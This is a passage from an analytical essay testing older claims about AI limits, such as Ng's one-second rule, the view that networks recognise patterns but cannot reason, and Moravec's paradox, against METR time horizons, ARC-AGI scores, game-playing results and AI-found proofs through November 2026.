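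The choice of curve also has some odd effects. When METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success for Claude Opus 4.6, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. The model had actually failed a few very easy tasks, and those failures made the fitted curve flatter, so it extended further into the long tasks. Several other curves that METR tried lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%, which generally left them within the published confidence intervals.

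These errors make little difference to the one-second rule, because even if the true figure for November 2026 were lower by a factor of 2.3, it would still be almost 12 hours.

The rule depends more on whether a task's length is a good measure of its difficulty. On average it is a fairly good one, since Kwa and colleagues found that models' average success rate fell steadily as tasks got longer. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. It was therefore much easier for models to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

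Individual tasks vary even more. METR looked at tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a manager can't tell from length alone whether AI will complete a particular two-hour job, even if length correctly predicts the average success rate over many such jobs.

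The last criticism is that METR's tasks are too tidy. They have clear instructions and results that a computer can score, while much real work has neither. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. At 80% success, the forecast horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's actual horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none of the models met the group's standard for its own employees.

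METR accepts much of this. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as changing surroundings or limited resources, and found that models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but were improving at a similar rate on both. On some of METR's own programming work, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained the code, and the AI's results matched what the contractors' times would predict. METR therefore advises reading "a two-hour task" as one that a new hire could do in two hours. It also expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

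Naam's ratios are evidence mainly against the forecasts that other people extrapolated from METR's results, and less against the measurements. They do show that "27 hours" does not mean 27 hours of any office job. But even the lowest figure is far above the one-second rule's limit. Faisal puts Google's horizon on real work, at 80% success, at about nine minutes, which is 540 times that limit.

### When the model must answer at once

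Ng was writing about systems that turn an input straight into an output, so it is arguably unfair to test his one-second rule with agents that can plan, run programs and try again. For a fairer comparison, researchers can make a language model answer immediately, with no chain of thought, and measure its *single-pass horizon*, which is how long a task it can do this way, in terms of the time a person would need. *Think Fast*, a 2026 study, did this for models released since 2019. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was three minutes, with a confidence interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes.

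The same team then tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, without chain of thought (no-CoT) in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. They gave it 37 benchmarks, including maths, programming, science questions and puzzles, and told it to begin its reply with the final answer. It almost always did, and it produced no hidden reasoning.

The team had trouble measuring Astra because it scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, and there were too few harder tasks to show where it would start to fail. A curve fitted to the 31 benchmarks with very short answers gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest task. The team then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour.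 The team's best guess was 15 to 40 minutes.

One reader asked what evidence supported the zeros. The team answered that Astra already did badly on some puzzles that take people only a few minutes, so it would be surprising if it could do a 32-hour task without any working. That seems right, but the number of imaginary benchmarks is arbitrary and affects the estimate. The estimate is 1.1 hours with a single imaginary benchmark of two-hour tasks, and 16 minutes with twenty benchmarks of two hours or more.

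The horizon at 80% reliability depends much less on the assumption. It is about 1.5 minutes with the ten imaginary benchmarks and one minute without them. This horizon is probably the better one to compare with Ng's rule, since a business that automates a task usually needs the automation to work more than half the time. It is still 60 to 90 times as long as Ng's one second, so his limit is too low even for models that answer at once, though by a far smaller margin than for agents.

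Progress was also faster than the team had expected. *Think Fast* predicted that single-pass horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. If the team's best guess is right, Astra passed 7 minutes in 2026 and may have reached 30.

A model can do in one pass what takes a person several minutes, probably partly because people spend much of that time reading the question and recalling facts. A model processes all the words of a question together and has already learned many facts in training. The amount of computation in a single pass can also vary. When the team added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each question, Astra's score in competition maths rose from 77% to about 89%. The numbers contained no information about the problem, but they gave the model more places in which to compute.

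The results still fit the old explanation in one respect. Astra's single-pass horizon was only about 15 seconds on KenKen, an arithmetic puzzle on a grid, and 28 seconds on crosswords, compared with about 24 minutes in competition maths. People usually solve KenKen by trying a number and going back if it leads to a contradiction. That is hard to do without writing anything down, and Astra solved only 15% of the puzzles.

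### The prediction about video games

Another test of the limit is Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's prediction that machine learning would do worse at games that need long memory and background knowledge than at games of quick reactions.

The rule described the AI systems of its time well. In 2015 DeepMind published results for a network that had learned to play 49 Atari games and was better than a professional games tester at many of the fast ones. The network chose each move from the last four frames it had sampled, which covered about a quarter of a second of play. It scored nothing at *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must find keys and carry them to doors in other rooms. Lack of memory was only part of the reason. The network learned from points, and a beginner pressing buttons at random almost never earns a first point in that game.

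Researchers overcame these problems fairly quickly. They gave networks a form of memory and rewarded them for reaching unfamiliar places. In 2018 an OpenAI system beat the average human score at *Montezuma's Revenge*, and in 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual Atari set. *Dota 2* is a team game that hides most of the map and often lasts 45 minutes. In 2019 an OpenAI system beat its reigning world champions under slightly simplified rules, after practising for the equivalent of about 45,000 years.

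The prediction was right that machines would master quick games first, but the gap lasted only a few years. Games that need background knowledge took longer. The earlier game-playing systems learned only from play and had no wider knowledge of the world. Language models have such knowledge, and in May 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue*, a long adventure game full of puzzles and conversations. A strict reader might still count that as doing "less well", because it took hundreds of hours, many times longer than a typical player needs, and relied on software that a developer had written to help it keep track of the map.

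### Can AI do every one-second task?

Ng's actual claim is harder to test than the limit, because it covers an enormous number of tasks and has no deadline. Most of the evidence about his three examples comes from systems in regular use, so it doesn't separate what AI can do from what has been deployed.

AI is now fairly good at judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian. Many ordinary cars brake by themselves when someone steps into the road, and driverless taxis routinely make the same judgment. In 2022 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, found that cars with automatic braking for pedestrians had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than similar cars without it. It found no difference on unlit roads at night.

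Software also finds a lot of online abuse. Facebook reported that its systems spotted about a quarter of the hate speech it removed in late 2017 before any user complained, and 97% by late 2020. But those percentages leave out the hate speech the company failed to remove. Facebook's staff estimated, in internal documents leaked in 2021, that it might be acting on as little as 3–5% of the hate speech on the site. Some of the difficulty is that this example only partly fits the one-second rule. A person can recognise a slur in under a second, but may need to read a whole conversation to tell whether a remark is a threat or a joke between friends.

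Ng's security-video example has had the most uneven results. An official French committee evaluated software that monitored public cameras around the time of the 2024 Paris Olympics. The software was fairly good at detecting people in forbidden areas but much worse at detecting abandoned bags or people who had fallen over. A guard could usually recognise any of these at a glance. Eight years after Ng's article, AI could do all three of his tasks at least partly, but only its performance on the pedestrian task came close to what the rule suggests.

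Short computer tasks are a cleaner test of capability, and models still failed many of them in 2025. The OSWorld benchmark consists of 369 everyday tasks, such as changing a setting or editing a spreadsheet, and most take a person a few minutes at most. People complete about 72% of them. OpenAI's computer-using agent completed 38% in January 2025. In March 2026, the company's GPT-5.4 scored 75% on a corrected version of the benchmark, slightly above the human figure.

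These jobs take longer than a second, so failing them never contradicted Ng's rule. Reading the time from a clock with hands is a closer test of the rule. In September 2025 people got 89% right on ClockBench, a test that uses pictures of clocks, while the best model got 13%. By the spring of 2026 the best model score was about 50%. Models at that level could already do software tasks that take a professional several hours, so the length of the task had little to do with the failure. Training data may be part of the reason. Advertisers usually photograph clocks and watches at ten past ten, so a model sees relatively few pictures of other times labeled with the correct time. Ng called the need for huge amounts of data the "Achilles' heel" of supervised learning, but he didn't include that condition in his rule.

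## The rule that AI recognises patterns but cannot reason

In the late 2010s, deep learning was good at the quick judgments Ng had described but had little success with problems that take several steps of thought. Several well-known researchers argued that networks could recognise patterns but that reasoning was a different kind of task. They disagreed about whether deep learning would ever be able to reason.

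### Never, not alone, and not yet

Chollet published the strictest version on the blog of Keras, the deep learning software he created. He wrote that even with millions of descriptions of software products, each paired with the code engineers had written for it, nobody could train a deep learning model to read a new description and produce the code. He also thought deep learning could not do long-term planning or apply the scientific method, and that even learning to sort a list was "tremendously difficult" for a network. His claim amounts to "never by this method", because his reason for it applies to any amount of data. He expected progress from a different method, in which machines would learn computer programs built from reusable parts.

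Marcus was more careful about time, and qualified nine of his ten limits with "thus far". But he also wrote, without limiting the claim to the present, that deep learning "must be supplemented by other techniques" to reach human-like general intelligence. He wanted to combine it with symbolic AI, the older approach in which a program applies explicit rules to symbols, much as algebra does with x and y. His version of the rule is therefore closer to saying that deep learning cannot reason on its own. He gave examples of questions outside deep learning's scope, such as whether Prince William is taller than his baby son and whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. As far as he knew, nobody had even tried to answer such questions with deep learning.

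Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, said that AI could "not yet" reason. In the conference talk *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, Bengio (2019) borrowed two terms that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had made popular, System 1 for fast, intuitive thought and System 2 for slow, deliberate thought. His slides labelled System 1 "Current DL" and System 2 "Future DL". He doubted that larger networks and more data would be enough, and wrote elsewhere, "I believe we're missing something". But he expected the missing part to come from deep learning itself. He thought that attention, a technique that lets a network give more weight to the most relevant parts of its input, was already "opening the door" to System 2 tasks.

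### Why more examples seemed unlikely to help

Chollet based his argument on what a network is. Each layer transforms its numbers in a simple, smooth way, so a small change to the input normally makes only a small change to the output. A network with L layers computes

f(x) = f_L(… f_2(f_1(x)) …)

where f_1 is what the first layer does and f_L what the last one does. If a new input lies close to many examples, a smooth function will probably handle it well. If it lies far from all of them, nothing in the training has settled what the function does there.

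Marcus had shown the problem in 1997 with small networks. He trained them to copy a number written in binary, so that 12 gives 12. All the training examples were even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. The networks learned to copy those and some even numbers they hadn't seen, but they failed on every odd number. Given 15, for instance, a network answered 14, and adding layers didn't help. The training examples fitted both the rule "copy every digit" and the rule "copy every digit except the last, which is always 0".

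On this view, reasoning means getting the right answer in situations unlike any seen before. Chollet gave the example of a moon landing, where a network would need thousands or millions of trial launches to learn the right settings, while engineers can work them out from physics and succeed within a few attempts. More examples widen the range of problems a network can handle, but a new kind of problem will always fall outside that range, so no amount of data produces reasoning.

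The argument is a good one for a network that answers in a single pass and has to treat each problem as a whole. It is weaker for a network that can work in steps, because an unfamiliar problem may consist entirely of familiar steps. It is also hard to define "far" from the examples. Randall Balestriero, Jerome Pesenti and Yann LeCun showed in 2021 that when each example consists of more than about a hundred numbers, a new one almost never lies between the old ones in the strict geometrical sense. Ordinary photographs consist of many more numbers than that, yet networks still recognise new ones.

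### What more text achieved on its own

The claim that more data would not help is the easiest to check, because for several years AI companies mostly just trained larger networks on more text.

One early test used Winograd schemas, named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In a well-known example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the program must identify what "it" refers to. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. The grammar stays the same, so answering correctly apparently requires some knowledge of containers. Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed such sentences as a test of machine intelligence in 2012. People get more than 90% of them right. In a 2016 contest, the best program got 58%, not much better than guessing.

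GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text, got 71% on the Winograd Schema Challenge in February 2019. By the end of that year, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI had reached 90% with a network they trained further on thousands of similar sentences. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, a later paper by Davis, Morgenstern, Marcus and others, accepted that machines had beaten the test but not that they had acquired common sense, partly because a program can solve some of the sentences from word associations. The Allen Institute had removed many such giveaways from a harder set of sentences. Its best network got 79% on that set, and people got 94%. GPT-4 got 87.5% on it in 2023, so word association probably accounts for only part of the progress.

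Programming is a more direct test of Chollet's claim. In 2021 OpenAI took a version of GPT-3 and trained it further on public code, again only to predict what comes next. OpenAI tested the resulting model, Codex, on short descriptions of 164 small programs. Codex wrote a working program on its first attempt 29% of the time, while GPT-3 had managed none. This was a small version of the experiment Chollet had imagined four years earlier, and it required no new method.

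Larger programs were much harder for models. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, tests whether models can fix real bugs that users have reported in large open-source projects. At first, the best model fixed 2% of them. By late 2025, the best models could fix about 80% of a selected set of 500, but by then developers had changed other things besides the amount of training data.

### Writing out the steps

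The first change was chain of thought, in which a model writes out its working before it answers. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google gave a language model eight school maths problems with solutions, followed by a new problem to solve. When the examples gave only final answers, the model solved 18% of the new problems. When the examples showed the working, the same model, with no further training, wrote out its own working and solved 57%.

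Suppose a baker makes 12 trays of 8 rolls and sells 75 rolls. A model asked how many are left has to produce 21 directly if it must answer at once. If it can write first, it can put down 12 × 8 = 96 and then only has to work out 96 − 75. It may never have seen this problem, but it has seen plenty of multiplications and subtractions.

This undermines the argument from smooth functions. Each pass through the network is still a smooth function, as Chollet described, but the model then has to choose one definite word, which becomes part of the next input. The process is a loop that reads and writes symbols, which is roughly how a computer runs a program. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal have proved that a language model of the usual design can solve only a limited class of problems if it answers in one pass. They also proved that if it can write enough intermediate steps, it can in principle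 solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Their results don't show whether training will find the right settings for the network, but they do counter Chollet's claim that most programs cannot be expressed as deep learning models.

### Training on answers a computer can check

Language models that only imitated written solutions often made a mistake early on and continued without correcting it, perhaps because people usually publish the finished solution and leave out the false starts.

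The second change was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was the first well-known model trained this way. It solved 74% of the problems in a hard American school maths competition, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI published few details of its method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in January 2025.

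DeepSeek started with an ordinary language model and a large set of maths and programming problems. The model made a group of attempts at each problem, say 16, and wrote a chain of thought for each. A simple program then marked them. For maths it compared the final answer with the correct one, and for programming it ran the code. In the simplest case a right answer earns a reward r of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and each attempt gets the score

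A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the words in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these scores. Nobody shows the model how to reason. On the same maths competition, DeepSeek's model improved from about 16% to more than 70%. Its chains of thought grew much longer, and it began to check its work and abandon approaches that weren't working.

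If all 16 attempts fail, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. So the method needs a model that already succeeds now and then. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found that models with the extra training did much better when given one attempt per problem, but that the original models solved as many problems or more when given hundreds. In these models, reinforcement learning seems mainly to have made the network do reliably what it could already do occasionally. If so, training on text had produced more reasoning ability than single answers revealed. AI companies have since used much more reinforcement learning, so the result may not apply to their latest models.

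### Chollet's own test

In 2019 Chollet published a set of puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1, to test the ability he thought networks lacked. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old ones doesn't help.

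For five years the results supported Chollet. The best contest entry got about 20% in 2020, and the 2023 winners got 30%, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests. ARC Prize (2024) reported a record of 55.5% in 2024, by programs written specially for the contest. General language models did far worse. GPT-3 scored zero in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, after four years of growth in data and computing power. In December 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's o3, a successor to o1, got 76%, or 88% with about 170 times as much computation. Chollet called it "a genuine breakthrough".

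ARC Prize has since released two harder versions.

| Test | What the solver has to do | Early score of a general model | Best score by November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra with no chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Find the rule that changes one grid into another | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98.5% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | The same, with rules that interact | 3% (o3, 2025) | 95.8% | 55% |
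| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Learn to play an unfamiliar game without instructions | 0.26% (March 2026) | 100%, or 81.2% on the standard setup | not tested |

The best scores on the two grid tests come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The last column, perhaps the most surprising, comes from *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. GPT-5.5 had scored only 28% and 1% under similar conditions. These puzzles had been a standard example of slow, deliberate thought in Bengio's division, and Astra solved most of them without writing anything down. The puzzles are public, so Astra may have been trained on some of them. The gain also didn't extend to every kind of puzzle, since Astra got only 31% on sudoku, barely more than GPT-5.5's 25%.

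The third version is closest to what Chollet meant by planning. The player is given a simple game, must work out by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning, and loses marks for using more actions than people need. When ARC Prize (2026) launched it in March, people could solve every game and the best AI scored 0.26%.

Some of that gap came from the way the test was run. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the official software discarded the model's earlier reasoning as the game went on. When its reasoning was kept, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, where a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% when it could also keep its hidden reasoning. According to ARC Prize's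 *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, in one of these runs it used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. The foundation said it had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI.

Scores still differ between the setups. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its reasoning kept and 70.3% on the standard setup, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%.

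Training on similar puzzles may also have raised these scores. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet and colleagues, 2026) argued that the best models' reasoning was still tied to what their training data covered. One Google model used the puzzles' standard colour code in its working although nobody had told it the code. This makes the rise on the two grid tests less impressive than it looks. Results on the third test are harder to explain this way, because ARC Prize keeps the games it uses for scoring private, though developers can practise on its public ones.

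Small networks have weakened the idea that deep learning always needs enormous amounts of data. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It learned from only about a thousand puzzles, including the solved examples in the puzzles it was tested on. It scored 44%, far above GPT-4o, which was trained on a large part of the internet, although the two scores come from different sets of puzzles.

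### The proofs of November 2026

Research mathematics is a demanding test of the rule, since a proof of an open problem cannot be in the training data.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which equals 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … for large enough s. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers. The hypothesis states that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only at points whose real part is one half. If this is true, the number of primes up to x never differs from a standard estimate by much more than the square root of x. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

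Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, the two formulas still differ only in their plus and minus signs. A fast method for calculating the determinant uses a number of additions and multiplications that grows roughly as the cube of the table's width. The new proofs establish that for the permanent, the number of operations must eventually outgrow every fixed power of the width. Both proofs come with versions in Lean. The conjecture is an algebraic counterpart of the more famous P ≠ NP, which the proofs don't settle.

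These results are hard to describe as pattern recognition without reasoning, because a text that merely resembles a proof will not pass a proof checker. The Riemann proof is less clear evidence of what AI can do alone, because Alpöge guided the approach until, in Alpöge's words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

### Did something have to be added?

Defenders of the rule can fairly reply that developers had to change the method. Chollet was writing about networks that go straight from input to output, and GPT-4o's score of 5% suggests that more data alone was producing little progress on his puzzles. In December 2025, ARC Prize described reasoning systems as a new technology, as important as the invention of language models.

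Marcus has made a similar case for symbols, arguing in 2025 that when models such as o3 run code to solve a problem, they are the neural-symbolic hybrids he had asked for. A proof checker would count as symbolic AI too. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, offers some support. Their purely symbolic program solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Combined with the previous year's best neural entry, it scored 31.5% on the contest leaderboard, better than either did alone. But the winner of the 2026 contest scored 91%, up from 24% the year before, so a hybrid of this kind was not the only way forward.

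The reply works better for Marcus than for Chollet. Chollet explicitly included reinforcement learning in 2017, writing that a network would need thousands of moon launches whether it learned by supervised or reinforcement learning. The networks inside today's reasoning models are still layers of smooth functions adjusted by back-propagation. Codex wrote short programs without either of the later changes, and Astra solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with no written steps and no tools. So if Chollet's rule is read as a claim about what these networks cannot do, it is wrong about programming, his main example. His narrower point, that adding more examples would not be enough, was right about his own puzzles for several years but wrong about Winograd schemas and short programs.

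The scientific method was also on his list, and AI's record there is more mixed. R&D World described a test in which AI agents had six days and $3,000 each to carry out research. They reviewed the literature, ran experiments and wrote papers, but kept pursuing weak hypotheses, and reviewers rejected the results.

Bengio's version has aged best. He expected reasoning to come from an extension of deep learning, and he singled out attention as a tool, which is now central to nearly all language models. His more specific proposals, such as networks made of loosely connected modules, have had little visible influence.

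### Do the models only imitate reasoning?

Some critics accept these scores but still deny that the models reason. They argue that a model reproduces the form of reasoning it has seen, and that this becomes obvious when a problem is slightly unusual or longer than normal.

Marcus had early evidence of the first kind. He cited a 2017 experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang added one irrelevant sentence to passages that networks had to answer questions about. Average accuracy across 16 networks fell from 75% to 36%. In 2024, researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school maths problems. One problem was about a boy who picks kiwis on three days, and it included the detail that five of them were a bit smaller than average. Several models subtracted the five. Accuracy on such problems fell by up to 65 percentage points for weaker models and by about 17 for an early version of o1.

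In Apple's best-known study on the subject, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues tested models on puzzles that they could gradually make longer and harder. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 moves for three disks and 1,023 for ten. Reasoning models beat ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both kinds failed completely beyond a certain size. As the reasoning models neared that point, they wrote shorter chains of thought, even though they had room for longer ones. They did no better when the researchers gave them the solution method to follow.

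Alex Lawsen, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published a reply within days. He pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles the models failed in the study had no solution. He also found that models could write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and argued that they had failed to list the moves only because the list exceeded their output limit. He later said that the reply had started as a joke and contained mistakes. He was right about the impossible puzzles, but output limits explain only part of the result. Models were already failing often with eight disks, which take 255 moves, a list that fits easily within the limit.

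The build-up of small errors over a long task is probably a better explanation. At 99% accuracy per move, a model has only about an 8% chance of getting all 255 right. Most people would also make a mistake somewhere in a list that long, and nobody would conclude that they can't reason. If this explanation is right, better models should manage much longer sequences, and they do. Akshit Sinha and colleagues found later in 2025 that GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps of a simple task in one go, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues then had a small language model solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They gave it the method, asked for one move at a time, and chose each move by a vote among several answers. This shows that failures in carrying out a known method can be fixed, though it doesn't test whether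 the model could have found the method itself.

The objection about length has lost most of its force against current models. A proof of 17 million lines is far longer than any list of Hanoi moves, and the proof checker catches errors before they spread, as voting did for Meyerson's team. The objection about unfamiliar problems still looked strong in May 2026, when The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 both scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Four months later, Astra had a nearly perfect score. ARC Prize warns that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Its next test, which it hopes to launch in early 2027, is about inventing new ideas.

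## Moravec's paradox, that reasoning is easy and movement is hard

Moravec (1988) wrote in *Mind Children* that it was "comparatively easy" to get computers to show "adult level performance on intelligence tests or playing checkers", but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. People now call this Moravec's paradox, although Marvin Minsky, Rodney Brooks and other AI researchers made the same observation in the 1980s. According to Wikipedia's article *Moravec's paradox*, Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, called the idea a "myth" of the field in 1983.

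The paradox is 28 years older than Ng's one-second rule, but people still use it to predict what AI will do next. If tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa, AI should take over scientific research before it folds laundry. In 2025 Hinton recommended plumbing as a career because he expected AI to take a long time to match people at physical work.

### Opposite rules for different machines

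Moravec thought computers were good at reasoning and bad at perception. This is nearly the opposite of the patterns-not-reasoning rule, since Chollet and Marcus thought neural networks were good at perception and bad at reasoning. Each description fit the machines of its time.

Moravec was thinking of symbolic programs such as STRIPS, which researchers in California wrote around 1970 to plan a robot's actions. STRIPS starts from a list of facts, such as "block A is on the table". Each action has conditions that must be true beforehand, facts that it adds to the list and facts that it removes. The program searches for an action that adds the goal fact, then for actions that meet that action's conditions, and so on back to the facts it started with. For example, the robot must be holding A to put it on B, and it can pick up A only if nothing is on top of A.

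A short program can do this kind of reasoning if somebody supplies the facts. Getting those facts from a camera was much harder. The robots of the 1970s that needed hours to find and pick up a few blocks struggled mainly with seeing and grasping.

A chess program can store the pieces on a board in 32 bytes, using half a byte for each of the 64 squares. A one-megapixel colour photograph of the same board takes about three million bytes, and moving a lamp changes most of them. Programmers could write rules for working with the compact record, but not with the photograph.

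Supervised learning reversed this. People could label photographs by the million, but they had far fewer examples of reasoning in a form that a network could learn from. A task's difficulty for AI therefore depends partly on the method, which is a good reason not to apply either Moravec's rule or its reverse to a new kind of system.

### The argument from evolution

Moravec had an explanation that didn't depend on any particular kind of program. He wrote that the brain's sensory and motor areas contain "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world", whereas abstract thought is a "new trick", perhaps less than 100,000 years old. His argument has four steps:

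1. Perception and movement are very old, so evolution has had time to optimise them.
2. People therefore find them easy, even though they take an enormous amount of computation.
3. Abstract reasoning is recent, so evolution has not had time to optimise it.
4. Reasoning is therefore fairly simple in itself, and seems hard only because people are not yet good at it.

An old, highly optimised skill can still be easy to engineer, which weakens the first half of the argument. Mammals have kept their bodies at a steady temperature for more than a hundred million years, and a cheap thermostat does the same for a house. Engineers can also avoid problems that evolution had to solve, for example by giving a robot wheels. Moravec's argument would be stronger if it relied on the size of the brain areas involved. Vision occupies a large part of the human cortex, which suggests that it takes a lot of computation,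 however old it is.

The second half assumes that a recent skill must be simple, but reasoning might have appeared late because it needed so much else to be in place first. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a version of this objection in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), noting that Moravec himself said reasoning works only because much older sensory and motor knowledge supports it. If so, there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning for a machine to learn.

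Language models complicate both positions. They learned to reason without a body, so reasoning evidently doesn't require the ability to walk or grasp. But they had to be trained on a large part of everything people have written, which is hard to reconcile with Moravec's view that reasoning is simple.

### Has anyone tested the paradox?

Narayanan mainly objects that researchers repeat the paradox as fact, including in TED talks, although nobody has tested it. To test it properly, researchers would rate how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then plot the two ratings against each other. If the paradox holds, the points would slope downwards.

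He argues that the paradox looks true because AI researchers think only about tasks they find interesting. Thousands of tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as judging how bright a picture is or playing tic-tac-toe. Programmers solve these every day, and nobody writes about them. Other tasks are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered ancient scripts. Researchers make so little progress on those that they seldom discuss them either.

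The other two groups do get attention. Tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, such as playing soccer, make good tests of progress because people have shown they are possible. Tasks that are hard for people and easy for AI, such as searching the web, are useful enough to attract a lot of investment.

An invented example shows the effect. The scores below run from 1 for very easy to 10 for very hard.

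| Task | Difficulty for people | Difficulty for AI | Do researchers discuss it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a photograph is light or dark | 1 | 2 | No |
| Play tic-tac-toe | 2 | 1 | No |
| Pick up a sock | 1 | 8 | Yes |
| Load a dishwasher | 2 | 9 | Yes |
| Multiply two ten-digit numbers | 8 | 1 | Yes |
| Find one name in a million documents | 9 | 2 | Yes |
| Predict next year's hit songs | 8 | 9 | No |
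| Read an undeciphered script | 9 | 8 | No |

A correlation of +1 means that two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, and −1 means that one falls in a straight line as the other rises. The correlation between the two kinds of difficulty is exactly zero across all eight tasks but −0.96 across the four that researchers discuss, so someone who looked only at those four would think the paradox almost always holds.

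The example shows that selecting which tasks to consider can create the pattern, but not that it did. It also doesn't explain why the two tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI are both physical, while the two that are hard for people and easy for AI both involve symbols. Moravec's claim was about that division, and ignoring the other four tasks didn't create it. Those four do weaken his claim, however, because they include deciphering a script, which is abstract thought but hard for machines, and judging brightness, which is perception but trivial for them.

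Nobody seems to have drawn Narayanan's graph for a neutral sample of tasks. The closest work is METR's research on time horizons. Within METR's software tasks, models fail more often at tasks that take people longer, which is the opposite of what the paradox predicts. But when METR estimated horizons in other fields in 2025, it found that horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. So within one kind of work, what is hard for people may usually be hard for AI, but AI is still worse at work that depends on seeing and acting than at work with text.

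A better test could draw tasks at random from official descriptions of occupations, like the ones Autor and colleagues used. That test would still leave out most of what a one-year-old can do, because those skills aren't paid work.

Narayanan also thinks the paradox does harm. He says people who think reasoning is a separate, easy skill are too quick to predict from success at chess that AI will soon run companies or governments. But programs like STRIPS worked only in small worlds with complete rules, and Watson did badly outside its quiz show. People who think robotics is hard assume they needn't prepare for sudden job losses there. He calls this "false comfort" because a breakthrough could come at any time.

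He doesn't offer a better rule. Factories took 40 years to replace steam power with electricity, and he expects new AI capabilities to spread slowly enough that governments can respond to them once they exist. That may be sensible advice about deployment, but it won't help someone choosing a career who wants to know what machines will be able to do in twenty years.

### Sight came before reasoning

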